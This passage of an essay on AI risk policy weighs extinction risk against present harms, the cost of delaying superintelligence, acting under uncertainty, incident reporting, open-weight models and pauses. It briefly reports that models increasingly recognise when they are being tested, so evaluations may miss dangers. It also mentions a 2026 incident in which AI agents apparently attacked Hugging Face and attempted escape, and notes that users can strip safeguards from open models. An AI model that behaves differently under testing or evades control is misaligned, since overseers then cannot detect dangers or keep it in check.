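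One objection is that work on extinction risk takes resources away from work on present harms. If a regulator with ten inspectors assigns five to extinction risk, only five remain for fraud and biased lending. Carlini replies that these harms and extinction lie on one spectrum. His main worry is AI that is cheap, tireless and will do anything, such as systems that send convincing fraudulent emails to millions of people or let a government watch everyone at once. He regards human extinction as the same kind of problem with a much more capable model, and he wants people who worry about either to stop fighting each other.

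He is right when one measure serves both purposes. For example, an inspector with enough access to test a model for bias can also test it for deception. But research on supervising superintelligence will not help someone who has just been denied parole because of a faulty algorithm, and in such cases people have to choose between them.

### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might find ways to save many of them. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, now emphasises the lives that could be lost by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

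In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%. Many people would refuse a 90% chance of dying tomorrow, whatever the average. Still, the model shows that a small risk of extinction is not by itself a reason never to build superintelligence.

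The more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and is almost zero when the risk is already low. An early launch is also favoured when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Whether delaying advanced AI by a year is worthwhile depends heavily on the starting risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose the delay deprives those people of their chance of a much longer life and harms no one else. For people now alive, it is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The extra year of research would have to remove most of a 1% risk, but only about a twenty-fifth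 of a 20% risk.

Much also depends on how many lives superintelligence would save. Drug trials take years no matter how clever the designer is, and less capable AI may deliver some of the same cures. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an earlier paper by Jones, examines how much risk to accept for faster growth. Houlden's extension of it finds that the case for accepting high risk weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. The case should also weaken if medicine can advance without superintelligence.

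The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, because a patient decides for herself, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers agree on, cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and acknowledges that much of the world has no part in the discussion. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, would gain a great deal from longer lives, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *full speed ahead*, he calls arguments for accelerating AI in the present circumstances "abhorrent".

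Bostrom counts only people now alive, and he stresses that a full judgement would have to include other factors. If future generations count too, a few years of delay matter much less than a permanent loss. He argued in 2003 that, for this reason, even very long delays could be worthwhile. The case for a long pause when the probability of catastrophe is low depends on counting future generations, although the case for spending money to reduce the risk does not.

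### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments have to decide while much of this remains uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in useless or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

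Fast progress makes lawmakers more likely to act too late or too early. Frontier models improve from month to month, but a major law usually takes years. Changes in the technology have also weakened rules that lawmakers wrote early. Some of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Inference scaling, which uses more computing power when a model runs, can make a model more capable without crossing that threshold.

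Faster progress makes it riskier to wait for a warning because it leaves less time to respond. Suppose a clear warning sign appears three doublings of the time horizon before AI becomes dangerous, and an effective defence takes 18 months to set up. If each doubling takes seven months, people have 21 months and finish three months early. If each takes four months, they have 12 months and finish six months late.

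The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not refute that conclusion, because the agents never came close to escaping permanently. But a government that relied on the review would have known little about how agents behave in large groups.

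One partial solution is to decide in advance how to respond if models become more dangerous. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which set out the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches a certain capability. A law could do the same, so that an expensive rule takes effect only when tests find a specified danger. This works only if the tests find the danger, and they may miss it because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

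### Measures that both camps can support

Another way to ease the dilemma is to produce evidence faster. *Incident reporting* requires developers to tell a public body when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. Sceptics who expect few serious incidents should welcome a record that could prove them right, and people who are worried would get earlier warning. Bommasani and colleagues say existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers. The Singapore Consensus also calls for better reporting by frontier developers.

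Outside evaluation is useful to both camps because developers know how they trained their models and what went wrong in internal tests, and have commercial reasons to keep much of this private. Bommasani and colleagues propose protecting employees who report dangers and giving independent testers a *safe harbour*, which protects them from legal action for testing a model in good faith.

Stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease are worth having even if advanced AI never arrives. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as keeping backups offline and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything. To guard against biological attacks, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile medical supplies and build networks that detect outbreaks early. Narayanan and Kapoor already favour this kind of resilience.

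People from both camps have worked on the same documents. Hinton and Narayanan both advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Kapoor was one of its writers. Bengio and Narayanan both reviewed a draft of the California report. These roles don't imply agreement with every proposal, and the international report contains no policy recommendations, by design.

Agreement is also easier because these measures are still small. Bengio and colleagues mention industry-linked funding commitments for resilience in the tens of millions of dollars, which would be well under a dollar per American. They found little evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harm from AI, and sceptics would have good reason to ask for better evidence if a programme cost 1% of GDP, or $850 per American every year.

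### Open models and pauses

The camps disagree more about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can study these models closely, and small companies can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect. But Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious users can remove a model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall the model once copies have spread.

Limits on open models would also give the few companies with closed models more power over everyone else. Fewer outsiders could check those companies' claims, and a fault in one widely used model could affect hospitals, banks and schools at once. Someone worried about AI risk can accept all this and still think some future model will be too dangerous to release.

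One proposed compromise is to judge each release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do. This avoids banning models that add almost none. But small increases accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high, even though no single release looked alarming. A developer can also release a model to progressively larger groups, which gives testers time to find problems before the last step, after which the model can't be withdrawn.

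Pauses divide people even more, because the starting estimate of the risk matters so much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and a worried person who puts it at 20% could agree on how many people would die because of a delay and how much research it would allow, and still reach opposite conclusions. They might agree more easily on a pause that begins only after outside evaluators find a specified danger. The sceptic would expect it never to begin, and the worried person would prefer it to no plan for a pause. They would still have to agree in advance on what the evaluators should look for.
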